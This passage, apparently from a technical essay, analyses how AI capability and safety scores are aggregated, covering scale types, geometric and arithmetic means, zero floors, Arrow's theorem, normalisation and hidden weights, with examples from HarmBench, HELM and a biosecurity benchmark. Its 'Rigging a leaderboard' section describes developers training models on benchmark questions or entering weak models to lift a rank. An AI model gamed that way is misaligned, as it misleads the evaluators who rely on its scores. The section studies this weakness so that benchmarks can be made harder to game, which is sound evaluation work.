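AI scores often mix scale types. For example, a score might combine task length, which is on a ratio scale, with latent ability, which is on an interval scale. The logarithm of task length and the ability score can each shift separately, so by the argument above the combined score must be a weighted sum of the two. But the ability scale can also be multiplied by ten, which makes ability count ten times as much. The ranking stays the same under such changes only if one of the weights is zero, so the score can use task length or ability but not both.

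Welsch reports the same result for water-quality indices that combine temperature with pollutant loads. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya generalizes the problem, and *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) gives a version that covers seven types of scale. If the components fall into groups that are not comparable with each other, and the score is continuous and meets some standard conditions, then one group determines every comparison and the others cannot even break ties.

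The philosophers Hedden and Nebel find this conclusion incredible for concepts such as democracy or welfare, which plainly have several dimensions that matter. They consider several ways to avoid it. Giving up continuity allows one component to take priority and the others to break ties, but then a tiny difference on the favoured component outweighs everything else. They are also reluctant to claim that the components are comparable, because they see no sense in comparing, for example, how free a country's elections are with how well it protects civil liberties. They prefer to reject the assumption that a scale type determines which rescalings an overall ranking must ignore, because they think this view of measurement is too restrictive.

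Builders of AI scores can attach units to the weights. Suppose experts judge that one extra hour of task length is as worrying as three extra points of compliance. Someone who switches to minutes must convert that rate to three points per 60 minutes, and the verdict stays the same. A plain weighted average passes the unit test if its weights carry units in this way. The theorems apply when the weights are bare numbers that stay at 0.5 while the units change. Attaching units requires the experts to choose a rate that reflects a real judgement. If they cannot agree on one, Welsch suggests computing many indices with different normalisations and averages and reporting how many show an improvement. Sometimes all the indices agree, but this method will not settle a close case.

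### Zeros and negative values

The main proof took logarithms, which are undefined at zero, and geometric means behave badly when a component can be zero, as failure rates can. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, however high the other components are. On a risk score, a model that complies with no requests on one test and 90% on another gets √(0 × 90) = 0, so it rates as perfectly safe and ranks ahead of a model that complies with 1% on both. On a safety score, where high numbers are good, a zero on one component gives the model the lowest possible score, which a builder might want as a kind of veto.

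Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, show that once zeros are possible, no continuous score can both keep the same ranking whatever unit each component uses and always rise when a component rises. Two components are enough to show why. If (1, 0) ranks at least as high as (0, 1), then changing the first component's unit can turn (1, 0) into (0.001, 0), or make its first component any smaller positive number, while (0, 1) stays the same. The ranking must not change, so (0.001, 0) also ranks at least as high as (0, 1), and by continuity so does (0, 0). But (0, 0) should rank below (0, 1), because its second component is smaller and its first is equal. If (0, 1) ranks higher than (1, 0) instead, the same argument works with the components swapped.

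Builders usually replace zeros with a small positive floor such as 10⁻⁹, and the choice of floor can change which model looks riskier. Suppose one model complies with 0% of requests on one test and 90% on another, while a second model complies with 2% on both and so scores 2. With a floor of 0.1%, the first model scores √(0.1 × 90) = 3 and looks riskier. With a floor of 0.01% it scores 0.95 and looks safer, and with 10⁻⁹ it looks thousands of times safer. The ranking flips at a floor of about 0.044%, a number that, like the 18-minute unit, has little to do with danger. Adding a small constant to every result, not just the zeros, has the same flaw. It also fails the unit test, because the same constant is a different length of time in hours than in minutes.

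Another option is to drop the component that causes the problem. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) rates how economically organisations use AI models. One of its three metrics is the logarithm of a ratio, which is undefined for two of the 39 organisations because the denominator is zero. The index scores those two on the remaining metrics. This avoids an arbitrary floor, but the two organisations' scores then measure something slightly different from everyone else's. In a safety score, it would mean leaving out the test on which a model did best.

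A better-justified floor is the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, since a model with no failures in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero. If a model fails none of 300 independently chosen prompts, the upper end of a 95% confidence range for its failure rate is about 1%. If it fails none of 3,000, the upper end is about 0.1%. Using this limit in place of the observed rate, for every model and every test, removes the zeros and bases the floor on evidence instead of taste. It also means that running more tests lowers the risk score of a model that never fails. That seems defensible, since more testing gives more reason for confidence, but readers need to know that the score now reflects uncertainty about the failure rate as well as how dangerous the model is.

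Negative values cause even more trouble. An evaluator may record how many minutes an AI model saves people on a laboratory task and how many dollars it saves them on a cyber task. Each measure has a true zero and its own unit, and either can be negative if the model hinders people. Weymark and Tsui proved that a continuous score that survives separate changes of these units must follow one component and ignore the other, even if the score is allowed to disregard some improvements. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof.

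The core of the proof, for two components, is a contradiction. A change of units can turn any profile with a gain on the first component and a loss on the second into any other profile of that kind, so all of them must rank on the same side of (0, 0). The same holds for profiles with a loss on the first and a gain on the second. Suppose both kinds rank below (0, 0). Then (0, −1) also ranks below (0, 0), and by continuity it ranks below (−δ, 0) for some small δ. Similarly, (−δ, 0) ranks below (0, −ε) for some small ε. But a change in the second unit turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged, so (0, −ε) must also rank below (−δ, 0), which is a contradiction. A parallel argument rules out both kinds ranking above (0, 0). One kind must therefore rank above and the other below, so the sign of a single component settles how every mixed profile compares with (0, 0). Nebel then shows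 that the same component settles all other comparisons. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's, with units in place of rankings.

### Failures or passes

The geometric mean can rank models differently on failure rates and pass rates, as shown earlier, but the arithmetic mean ranks them the same way on both. Suppose model C fails 1% of one test and 25% of another, and model D fails 10% of each. D does better on both averages, with a mean failure rate of 10% to C's 13% and a mean pass rate of 90% to C's 87%.

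| What the builder averages | Model C | Model D | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates, geometric mean | 5 | 10 | C |
| Pass rates, geometric mean | 86.2 | 90 | D |
| Failure rates, arithmetic mean | 13 | 10 | D |
| Pass rates, arithmetic mean | 87 | 90 | D |

The theorem does not apply here because subtracting a rate from 100 moves the zero to the other end of the scale, which is not a change of unit. A geometric mean depends on ratios, and the ratios between failure rates differ from those between pass rates. C fails the first test a tenth as often as D but passes it only 1.1 times as often.

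The geometric mean is more cautious than the arithmetic mean when higher values are better, but less cautious when higher values are worse, as with pollutants and failure rates. Welsch nonetheless calls it relatively prudent for pollutants, on the ground that under an arithmetic mean a finite improvement in one pollutant can offset any deterioration in another. Suppose a model fails 50% of one test and 1% of another. If the first rate rises to 60%, no improvement on the second test can restore the arithmetic mean, because the second rate can fall by only one percentage point. The geometric mean, however, returns to its old value once the second rate drops to about 0.83%. Similarly, a model that fails 90% of a pathogen test and 0.01% of a phishing test has a geometric mean of 0.95%, so it scores better than one that fails 1% of both.

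A builder who wants caution and a geometric mean should therefore average pass rates, and accept that the score will hardly distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 1% one. The builder could instead take the geometric mean of the odds of failure (failures divided by passes). Counting passes instead of failures inverts the odds, so the order of the scores reverses exactly, as it should. For C and D the mean odds of failure are 0.058 and 0.111, which favours C. This method is consistent but not cautious, and it breaks down when a failure rate is 0% or 100%.

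If the two rates are comparable, the mean that puts 80% of the weight on the worse result avoids the conflict. C scores 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.2 on failures and 79.8 on passes, against 10 and 90 for D, so D looks safer both ways. This mean fails the unit test, but two failure rates do not obviously need to pass it, because nobody writes one as a percentage and the other as a fraction except by mistake. A percentage point may represent more danger on one test than on the other, and a builder who thinks the difference is large has no basis for calling one result worse than the other.

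### A dispute about computer speed

Computer scientists had a version of this argument in the 1980s, over how to summarize a machine's speed on several test programs. They usually divided each running time by a reference machine's time and averaged the ratios. Suppose machine X takes 2 seconds on one program and 100 on another, and machine Y takes 8 and 25. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125, so Y looks about twice as slow as X. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.25 and 4, which also average 2.125, so X looks about twice as slow as Y.

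Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, argued that the geometric mean is the correct way to average such ratios. It gives X and Y equal scores whichever machine is the reference, because changing the reference only multiplies everyone's score by the same number. This would not hold under min-max normalisation, which also subtracts the minimum. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the result has no physical meaning. People who buy a computer want to know how long their work will take. X takes 102 seconds to run both programs and Y takes 33, so for someone who runs each program once, Y is about three times as fast and equal scores are misleading.

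Running times in seconds can meaningfully be added. *Extensive measurement in social choice* (Nebel 2024) describes the standard way of building a ratio scale, which is to compare objects that can be joined together so that their quantities add. Running one program after another adds their times in this way. Smith's total is therefore meaningful, provided the mix of programs matches what the user will run. Fleming and Wallace have a case when that mix is unknown. A larger input can make a test program run ten times as long, and the program then dominates the total although the machines have not changed. Without a known workload, the length of each program is as arbitrary as a unit, and the geometric mean is the score that does not depend on it.

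The right average for AI safety scores also depends on whether the workload is known. A developer that knows how often users make each kind of harmful request, and how much damage each kind of answer does, can estimate the total damage and should report it rather than only a geometric mean. Most published safety scores, however, come from test sets whose designers chose the number and difficulty of the prompts with no particular workload in mind. An arithmetic mean of those results resembles Smith's total, but without the workload it is no more physically meaningful than the geometric mean he criticised.

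## Does ranking models instead of averaging scores help?

Arithmetic and geometric means both use the sizes of the results, so whoever builds the aggregate score has to decide how a gap or ratio on one test compares with a gap or ratio on another. The builder can avoid that decision, as in the pentathlon example, by treating each test's ranking of the models as a vote, but still has to choose how to count the votes.

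Suppose three models comply with the following percentages of harmful requests on five tests (the numbers are invented).

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | 1 | 2 | 9 | A, B, C |
| Malware | 4 | 6 | 20 | A, B, C |
| Fraud | 10 | 12 | 30 | A, B, C |
| Self-harm | 8 | 3 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Harassment | 40 | 15 | 25 | B, C, A |

A model's mean win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons, across all tests and rivals, that it wins. A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so B comes first with 70%. The Borda count gives a model one point for every rival below it on every test. A, B and C score 6, 7 and 2 points, and the two methods always produce the same order if no models tie on a test.

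Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that does better on more tests higher. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests, A beats C on the same three, and B beats C on all five. Pairwise majority ranks A first. The Borda count ranks A below B because A finishes behind C as well as B on the other two tests, whereas pairwise majority ignores C when it compares A with B.

Rescaling a test with a strictly increasing function, such as squaring the harassment rates or taking logarithms of the malware rates, can't change any of these results. The lower of two numbers stays lower, so the last column of the table stays the same, and the three methods use only that column. Switching from failure rates to pass rates doesn't change the results either, because it reverses both the order of the numbers and the direction that counts as better. Splitting a test can still change the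 results, because each half counts as a separate test. If the builder splits each of the self-harm and harassment tests in two, B beats A by four tests to three.

### Arrow's theorem

When every component has its own ordinal scale, a continuous score that depends only on a model's own results has to follow a single component. Ranking methods seem to escape this, since every test has a vote. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has some other flaw. With at least three models and two tests, no method that uses only the order of the models on each test can meet all of these conditions:

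- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- It produces one consistent order, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two. (Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- No single test always decides the outcome.

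The conflict is easiest to see with three tests and a method that treats all tests alike and all models alike, though Arrow's theorem does not need this extra assumption. Suppose the tests rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three tests favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. The method must treat these three splits the same way. If it follows the majority, A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, which is a circle. If it follows the minority, the circle runs the other way.

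The method would have to call every two-to-one split a tie. Suppose three tests rank the models A, B, C; then A, C, B; then C, A, B. A and C split two to one, and so do B and C, so A ties with C and C ties with B. For the ranking to be consistent, A must then tie with B, even though every test puts A above B.

Mean win rate and the Borda count violate independence. Removing model C from the table moves A into first place, because A beats B on three of the five tests. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but violates consistency, because its results can form a cycle. Ranking the models by the pathogen test alone meets every condition except the last. The theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, which uses the sizes of the results and therefore depends on their units.

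Some methods avoid circular rankings but allow an added model to change the order of two others. Copeland's rule, for example, ranks each model by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) compared it with other methods on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with 30 systems on its leaderboard. Each run started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. Over 50 runs, an added system affected the order of the first two about 8 times per run under the Borda count, about 3 times under Copeland's rule and never under the arithmetic mean.

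### Circles and reversals on MMLU

*Beyond Arrow* examines how often these problems occur on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using results from Stanford's HELM project for 23 models. The voters are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

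The paper reports at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But a subject counts if any three of six metrics produce a circle among any three models, so each subject has thousands of chances to be counted. With accuracy, time and length as the metrics, pairwise majority still gave a consistent order in 81% of cases (3,825 of 4,731 combinations of a subject and a set of models).

Reversals were also common. For each subject, the paper orders the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then adds one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least one pair among the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus's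 rank on time but not GPT-3.5's.

*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) introduced a HELM leaderboard that ranks models by mean score, whereas earlier ones used mean win rate. It gave two reasons for the change, which were that win rates depend on other models in this way and that small differences in scores can invert ranks.

### When the orders have structure

Arrow's theorem assumes that an aggregation method must handle every possible combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* argues that real metrics do not produce every combination, and that pairwise majority meets Arrow's other conditions when the rankings have enough structure.

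The best-known structure is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black described in 1948. It holds if the models fit along a line so that, on each metric, they rank lower the further they are from the top model in either direction. On questions about human ageing, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. All three metrics fit this pattern with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and the older GPT-4 beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics. The formal logic results do not fit, because the middle model cannot come last on any metric, and each of the three models comes last on one.

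With an odd number of metrics, single-peakedness rules out circles. We sort the metrics from left to right by where their top models stand on the line, and call the middle metric's top model M. The middle metric and every metric after it rank M above any model to its left, and together they form a majority. The same argument works for models to the right, so M beats every other model. If we then remove M, the remaining orders are still single-peaked, so we can repeat the argument to find second place, third place and so on.

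*Beyond Arrow* considers two other structures that prevent circles. One is group separability, which means that any set of three or more models can be divided into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. This guarantees that there are no circles only when the number of metrics is odd. The other is near-consensus, which means that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

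The paper checked 3,486 settings, each a combination of a set of models and a set of metrics. Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%), and at least one of the three structures held on all 57 in 1,620 (46%). These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because four of the six metrics check whether the answer is correct and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate. Single-peakedness held on all subjects in 411 of the 415 settings that used only those four metrics, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 (33%) that included time or length.

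The structure also becomes rarer as the list of models grows. With three metrics, the orders in a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for sets of three models and 23% for sets of nine. The tie-breaking rule also matters, since only 1,208 settings pass under both alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. People designing a safety leaderboard with dozens of models and tests of unrelated hazards should not count on this structure, and adding a newly released model can remove it.

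If none of the structures holds, the paper recommends checking the majority results directly, because they may still give a consistent order. If they don't, one model may still beat all the others. If no model does, the builder can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets had any of the structures, but 40 gave a consistent order and another 21 had a model that beat all the others.

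### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024) had already reported a link between agreement and stability in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its tests disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for identical orders to 1 for orders that look random. They measured its sensitivity by how far an irrelevant change could rearrange the overall ranking. For benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would reorder that group most.

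Adding models cannot reorder a benchmark that averages scores, so Zhang and Hardt used another irrelevant change there. They considered what happens if someone replaces part of a test's answer key with random labels. If a share α of the key stays intact, a model that used to score s now scores on average

s′ = αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score on random labels. Since p is the same for every model, the noise multiplies every gap on that test by α. With α = 0.5, a lead of 10 points shrinks to 5. The effect on the ranking is the same as a change of that test's unit, so Zhang and Hardt were in effect searching for the units that would disrupt the ranking most.

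More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity, measured as the share of model pairs that change order, was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change reversed 12% of pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54%. The search for the worst change allowed extreme changes, such as shrinking the score gaps on one test to a hundredth of their size or less. When at least half of every answer key had to stay intact, the worst change still reversed 13% of OpenLLM's pairs.

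If all the tests agree, any sensible method gives the same ranking. The more they disagree, the more the ranking depends on how the builder combines them. People who build safety scores usually want tests of different hazards, so they should expect their rankings to be fragile. Win rates don't remove the problem. In more than half of the 11 win-rate benchmarks, adding lower-ranked models could shift a top model's rank by at least half the size of the top group.

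### Rigging a leaderboard

Developers have an incentive to train their models on a benchmark's questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tests a developer would have to train on for a given model to rank first.

For an average of scores, a developer's best strategy is provably to pick the tests with the most room for improvement until the gains close the gap with the leader. A model that trails by Δ points on average over m tests needs mΔ more points in total. For example, a model that trails by an average of 2 points over 50 tests needs 100 points, so two tests with 50 points of room each are enough.

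For the Borda count and mean win rate, Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of tests a developer would need is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This gives little practical protection because it concerns only the worst cases, and the researchers were able to compute exact answers for two real leaderboards. The table gives the median share of tests a developer would need, across all the models on each leaderboard.

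| Method | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

An average rewards the size of a gain, so a huge improvement on a few tests can be enough to lift a model to the top. With win rates, the most a model can gain from any test is first place on it. But the paper does not prove that win rates are always harder to rig, and its calculations assume that training on a test gives a perfect score on that test and leaves other scores unchanged. The median model is also far from the top, whereas the models most likely to be rigged are already close to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would bring 0.98% of models to the top under the average, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

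These calculations keep the list of models fixed, but a developer can add to it. In the example with five tests, A leads B under mean win rate when they are the only two models. B's developer could take first place by entering C, a weaker model that loses to B on every test. Entering C would not help B under pairwise majority or an average of scores.

### Gaps and danger lines

Ranks also hide the sizes of gaps, as in the earlier example of requests about nerve agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports six models' scores on five safety tests, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. One of the tests is HarmBench, which Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) uses to measure how well techniques for getting around a model's safeguards work. On HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.92, Llama 4 Maverick 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro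 0.65. The gap between second and third place is 26 times as large as the gap between third and fourth, but a ranking shows each as a difference of one place.

On SimpleSafetyTests, another of the five, all six models scored between 0.92 and 1.00. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page marks the test as saturated and lists 100 items, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to about one prompt. In a ranking, that prompt can count as much as the gap of 0.26 on HarmBench. Switching from average scores to mean win rate, with a tie counted as half a win, would leave the six models in the same overall order.

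A more serious problem for safety is that a ranking cannot show whether the best model is safe. If three models comply with 60%, 70% and 80% of requests for help with pathogens, the one at 60% still ranks first, and the order stays the same if all three rates fall a hundredfold. Whoever builds the ranking could add an imaginary model that has the highest acceptable rate on each test, then check which real models do better than it on most tests. But a model could do better on most tests and still exceed the limit on pathogens.

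## How do normalisation and weights change the result?

To preserve the size of the gaps between scores, the builder of an aggregate score has to put its components on a common range before adding them. This normalisation, along with the weights, determines how much each component counts, so a reader cannot work that out from the published weights alone. Yet people usually treat normalisation as a routine step and argue about the weights instead.

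### The hidden weight

Under min-max normalisation, a component with weight w contributes w(x − lowest)/R to the total, where x is the raw result and R is the range. Each additional raw unit therefore adds w/R. With a weight of 0.5, that is 0.05 if the range is 10 and 0.0125 if the range is 40.

Other methods have the same structure with a different divisor. With z-scores, one raw unit adds w/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. With fixed limits L and U, it adds w/(U − L). Each of the three methods also subtracts the same amount from every model's score, so in a weighted sum only the divisor affects the comparison.

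A change from hours to minutes now has no effect, because it multiplies the results and the divisor by the same factor. But under min-max and z-scores, how much a raw unit adds to the aggregate score depends on which models are on the list. Suppose four models take two equally weighted safety tests, on which higher scores are safer, and a fifth model, E, is added later.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
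|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 76 |
| C | 85 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 80 |
| E (added later) | 50 | 70 |

Model A leads model B by 10 points on the first test and trails by 6 on the second. Without model E, scores span 10 points on the first test and 20 on the second. Dividing each gap by the test's range gives A a lead of 10/10 = 1 on the first test and a deficit of 6/20 = 0.3 on the second, so with equal weights A is ahead by 0.35. Adding E widens the first range to 40 and leaves the second unchanged. A's lead on the first test shrinks to 10/40 = 0.25, which is less than its 0.3 deficit on the second, so B moves ahead. B overtakes A when the weakest model scores below about 57 on the first test, although that model's score has nothing to do with how safe A and B are.

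| Method | One raw point adds | A's lead over B without E | A's lead with E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | w/R | 0.35 | −0.025 |
| z-scores (population standard deviation) | w/σ | 1.02 | −0.095 |
| Division by the best result | w/best | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Fixed limits of 0 and 100 | w/100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Dividing by the best result gives the same answer both times only because E is not the best model on either test, since a new best result would change the divisor.

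Min-max normalisation also makes the gap between the best and worst models the same size on every test, however small it was originally. On SimpleSafetyTests, where the six models scored so close together, one prompt would change a model's score by an eighth of the scale.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) applies min-max normalisation to four sub-scores for twelve models and then takes their geometric mean. Gemini-2.5-Pro gets 100 because it did best of the twelve on every sub-score, which doesn't show that it is safe. Qwen2.5-0.5B gets 0 because a model that comes last on any sub-score gets 0 overall. Two of the four sub-scores correlate at 0.996, so the composite in effect counts one result twice. The paper acknowledges all this and offers the composite only as a description of each model's profile.

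### Importance and rates of exchange

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) distinguishes two senses of "weight". In everyday use, a bigger weight means that a component is more important, but in a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. If component j falls by one unit and component r rises by S units, the total changes by −wⱼ + wᵣS. The total therefore stays the same when S equals the ratio of the weights, wⱼ/wᵣ.

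Someone can think that help with pathogens matters more than help with phishing before anyone has designed a test for either. But the builder of an aggregate score can't work out from that opinion alone how many points on a phishing test should offset one point on a pathogen test, because that rate of exchange also depends on the units and ranges of the two tests.

Munda and Nardo recommend asking experts directly how much of one component they would trade for another. The experts consider two imaginary cases that differ on only two components, and adjust one result until the cases seem equally good. With N components, N − 1 such judgements determine all the weights if the weights must add up to 1.

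Suppose that, besides the earlier rate of three points of compliance for one hour of task length, experts also judge one extra point on a deception test to be as bad as two points of compliance. To use these rates after min-max normalisation, the builder must multiply each by its component's range. The calculation below compares a list of models whose task lengths span 8 hours with a longer list whose task lengths span 40 hours.

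| Component | Rate per raw unit | Range | Weight needed | Range with new model | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 3 | 8 hours | 17% | 40 hours | 50% |
| Compliance | 1 | 60 points | 42% | 60 points | 25% |
| Deception | 2 | 30 points | 42% | 30 points | 25% |

The weight on task length has to triple between the two cases to express the same expert opinions. If the builder leaves it at 17%, an hour counts for a fifth as much as before.

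Munda and Nardo argue that normalisation does not free weights from the scale of measurement. Their example replaces each country's GDP with its GDP per head, which is not quite a change of scale. Country C has the largest GDP of the three countries but the smallest GDP per head, so the two measures rank the countries differently. A real change of unit, such as from millions of euros to billions, would cancel when the builder divides each country's figure by the leader's. Munda and Nardo's conclusion still holds because the leader's figure is part of the data, so the weights needed to express a given rate of exchange between indicators change whenever that figure does.

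In their view, builders who want weights to mean importance must use voting rules based on pairwise majority. A component with a weight of 40% then has 40% of the votes, whatever its scale. Another option, which decision analysts call swing weighting, keeps the sizes of the gaps between results. Builders ask how much it matters to go from the worst result on a component to the best. The answer measures importance over that range, so it can serve as a weight in a sum as long as the range stays fixed.

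### One assay out of thirty

Skipping normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because the raw units then set the weights. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this mattered in a test of biological risk. It gave 15 language models 30 hazardous design tasks that involved proposing changes to proteins, and scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements. Each task has its own assay (a laboratory test), which reports results on its own scale.

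They compared three ways of combining the results. The raw composite adds the results on each assay's own scale. The Biosecurity Risk Score converts each result to a z-score, capped at ±3, and gives the tasks equal weight. The third method uses each proposal's rank among all the variants the assay measured.

The models' raw results spread over 25 units on one assay, for a bacterial toxin, and over at most about 4 units on any other task. Although nobody had decided that this toxin mattered more than the other 29 tasks, the ranking by the raw composite of all 30 tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by that assay alone, where 1 would mean the same order.

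The next table gives the correlations between the rankings when the models could use biological design tools. The first column includes refusals, and the second covers only the tasks that models answered.

| Rankings compared | Refusals included | Answered tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Score and rank | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Raw composite and Risk Score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Raw composite and rank | 0.60 | 0.20 |

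The Risk Score avoids the reversal that model E caused, because Wang and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation from all the variants in the assay, not from the listed models. Testing a sixteenth model would leave the first fifteen scores unchanged.

The Risk Score and the ranks agree closely, so the order of the models hardly depends on which of these two methods the builder chooses. This agreement isn't evidence that one standard deviation on a toxin assay is as dangerous as one on a drug-resistance assay. Weighting tasks equally also weights hazards unequally. Six tasks concern immune evasion or the failure of medical countermeasures, so that category gets 20% of the weight, while agriculture has one task and gets 3%.

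The zero point also matters, because a refusal contains no proposal to score. Wang and colleagues score refusals as 0, the average for the assay. On the toxin task, GLM-5.3 scored −0.16 with tools, so it counts as less dangerous there than the models that refused to help. Scoring refusals as −1.5 instead would correct this case and barely change the overall order under the Risk Score, where the old and new rankings correlate at 0.99. For the raw composite, the correlation is only 0.73, because the same deduction is large on some assays and small on others.

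### Moving the limits

Analysts who test a composite usually vary its weights, often by drawing them at random, and leave the normalisation limits fixed. In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024) instead kept the data and the published weights fixed and varied only the minimum and maximum values that the composite's builders had chosen.

Their first case is the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. The indicator for biodiversity habitat has limits of 0 and 1, but the countries' results run only from 0.252 to 0.786. Using these two values as the limits makes any gap between two countries on this indicator 1.87 times as large. The countries stay in the same order on the indicator, apart from ties that rounding creates or breaks, but some rise or fall by four places in the overall index. The index's builder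 could cancel the effect by multiplying the indicator's weight by 0.534, the ratio of the new range to the old one.

The Digital Economy and Society Index, which the European Commission uses to compare EU members, has an upper limit of 75% for the share of businesses that use AI. The highest share in the data was Denmark's 24%. When Kelemen and colleagues lowered the limit to 39%, each percentage point of AI use counted almost twice as much, and Denmark overtook Finland for first place. Two other pairs of countries next to each other in the ranking also swapped places. Under the most disruptive combination of limits that a computer search found across all 33 indicators, Belgium fell from 16th to 21st.

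Most of these shifts are small, and the last comes from a deliberate search for large changes. But the change at the top required only one new limit, and the original 75% was as much a matter of judgement as 39%. The Commission fixes its limits in advance so that it can compare editions over time, so it has to guess how far each indicator will eventually rise.

Builders of AI risk scores also have to guess an upper limit, and their guesses can differ by more. If the upper limit for task length is a working week of 40 hours, a model that can complete 16-hour tasks is 40% of the way up the scale. If the limit is a working year of 2,000 hours, the same model is at 0.8%. In a weighted sum, each hour therefore counts fifty times as much with the 40-hour limit as with the 2,000-hour limit.

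### Does normalising first make a score scale-invariant?

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes the AAI-Index, a weighted geometric mean of ten measures of an AI system's autonomy. He first converts each raw result r with

φ(r) = (r − L)/(U − L)

and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. L is normally a strong existing baseline and U a target, such as the performance of a team of experts. He lists scale invariance among the index's properties, on the ground that the function φ absorbs any order-preserving change to a component.

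For a change of unit this is correct, as long as the builder also converts L and U. Other order-preserving changes are a harder test. Suppose system A completes 10 tasks per dollar and has a normalised score of 0.9 on a second component, while system B completes 40 tasks per dollar and has a normalised score of 0.4. The limits for tasks per dollar are 1 and 100, and the two components have equal weights.

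| How the builder records tasks per dollar | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain number | √(0.091 × 0.9) = 0.29 | √(0.394 × 0.4) = 0.40 | B |
| As a logarithm | √(0.500 × 0.9) = 0.67 | √(0.801 × 0.4) = 0.57 | A |

The builder has converted the limits correctly in both rows, and A and B keep the same order on each component, but the verdict changes. Rewriting φ so that it begins by undoing the logarithm would restore the first row's verdict, which is presumably what "absorb" means. But in that sense every score is invariant, even the plain average of hours and percentages, because the data can always be converted back before averaging. The builder still has to decide whether going from 1 task per dollar to 10 is worth as much as going from 10 to 100, but now makes that decision by choosing φ instead of the scale.

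When we compare two models using a geometric mean, the divisor cancels but the subtraction of the lower limit L remains, the reverse of what happens in a weighted sum. With L = 0, a result of 60 is twice as good as 30. With L = 20, it is four times as good, since 60 − 20 = 40 and 30 − 20 = 10. Changing this baseline can therefore reverse the order of two systems that both beat it. A system that doesn't beat it on every weighted component gets 0 for the whole index.

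*From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper on statistical models of event sequences, avoids this problem by taking the geometric mean of each model's ratios to a reference model, which involves no subtraction. Fleming and Wallace recommended the same method for computer benchmarks.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts seven indicators for ten models on a common range, but warns that this does not make the test protocols equivalent. The sources include developers' own reports as well as independent benchmarks, and 13 of the 70 basic entries are estimates. The paper avoids emphasising how models rank on composite safety, which combines test behaviour with what companies disclose.

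### Fixed and moving references

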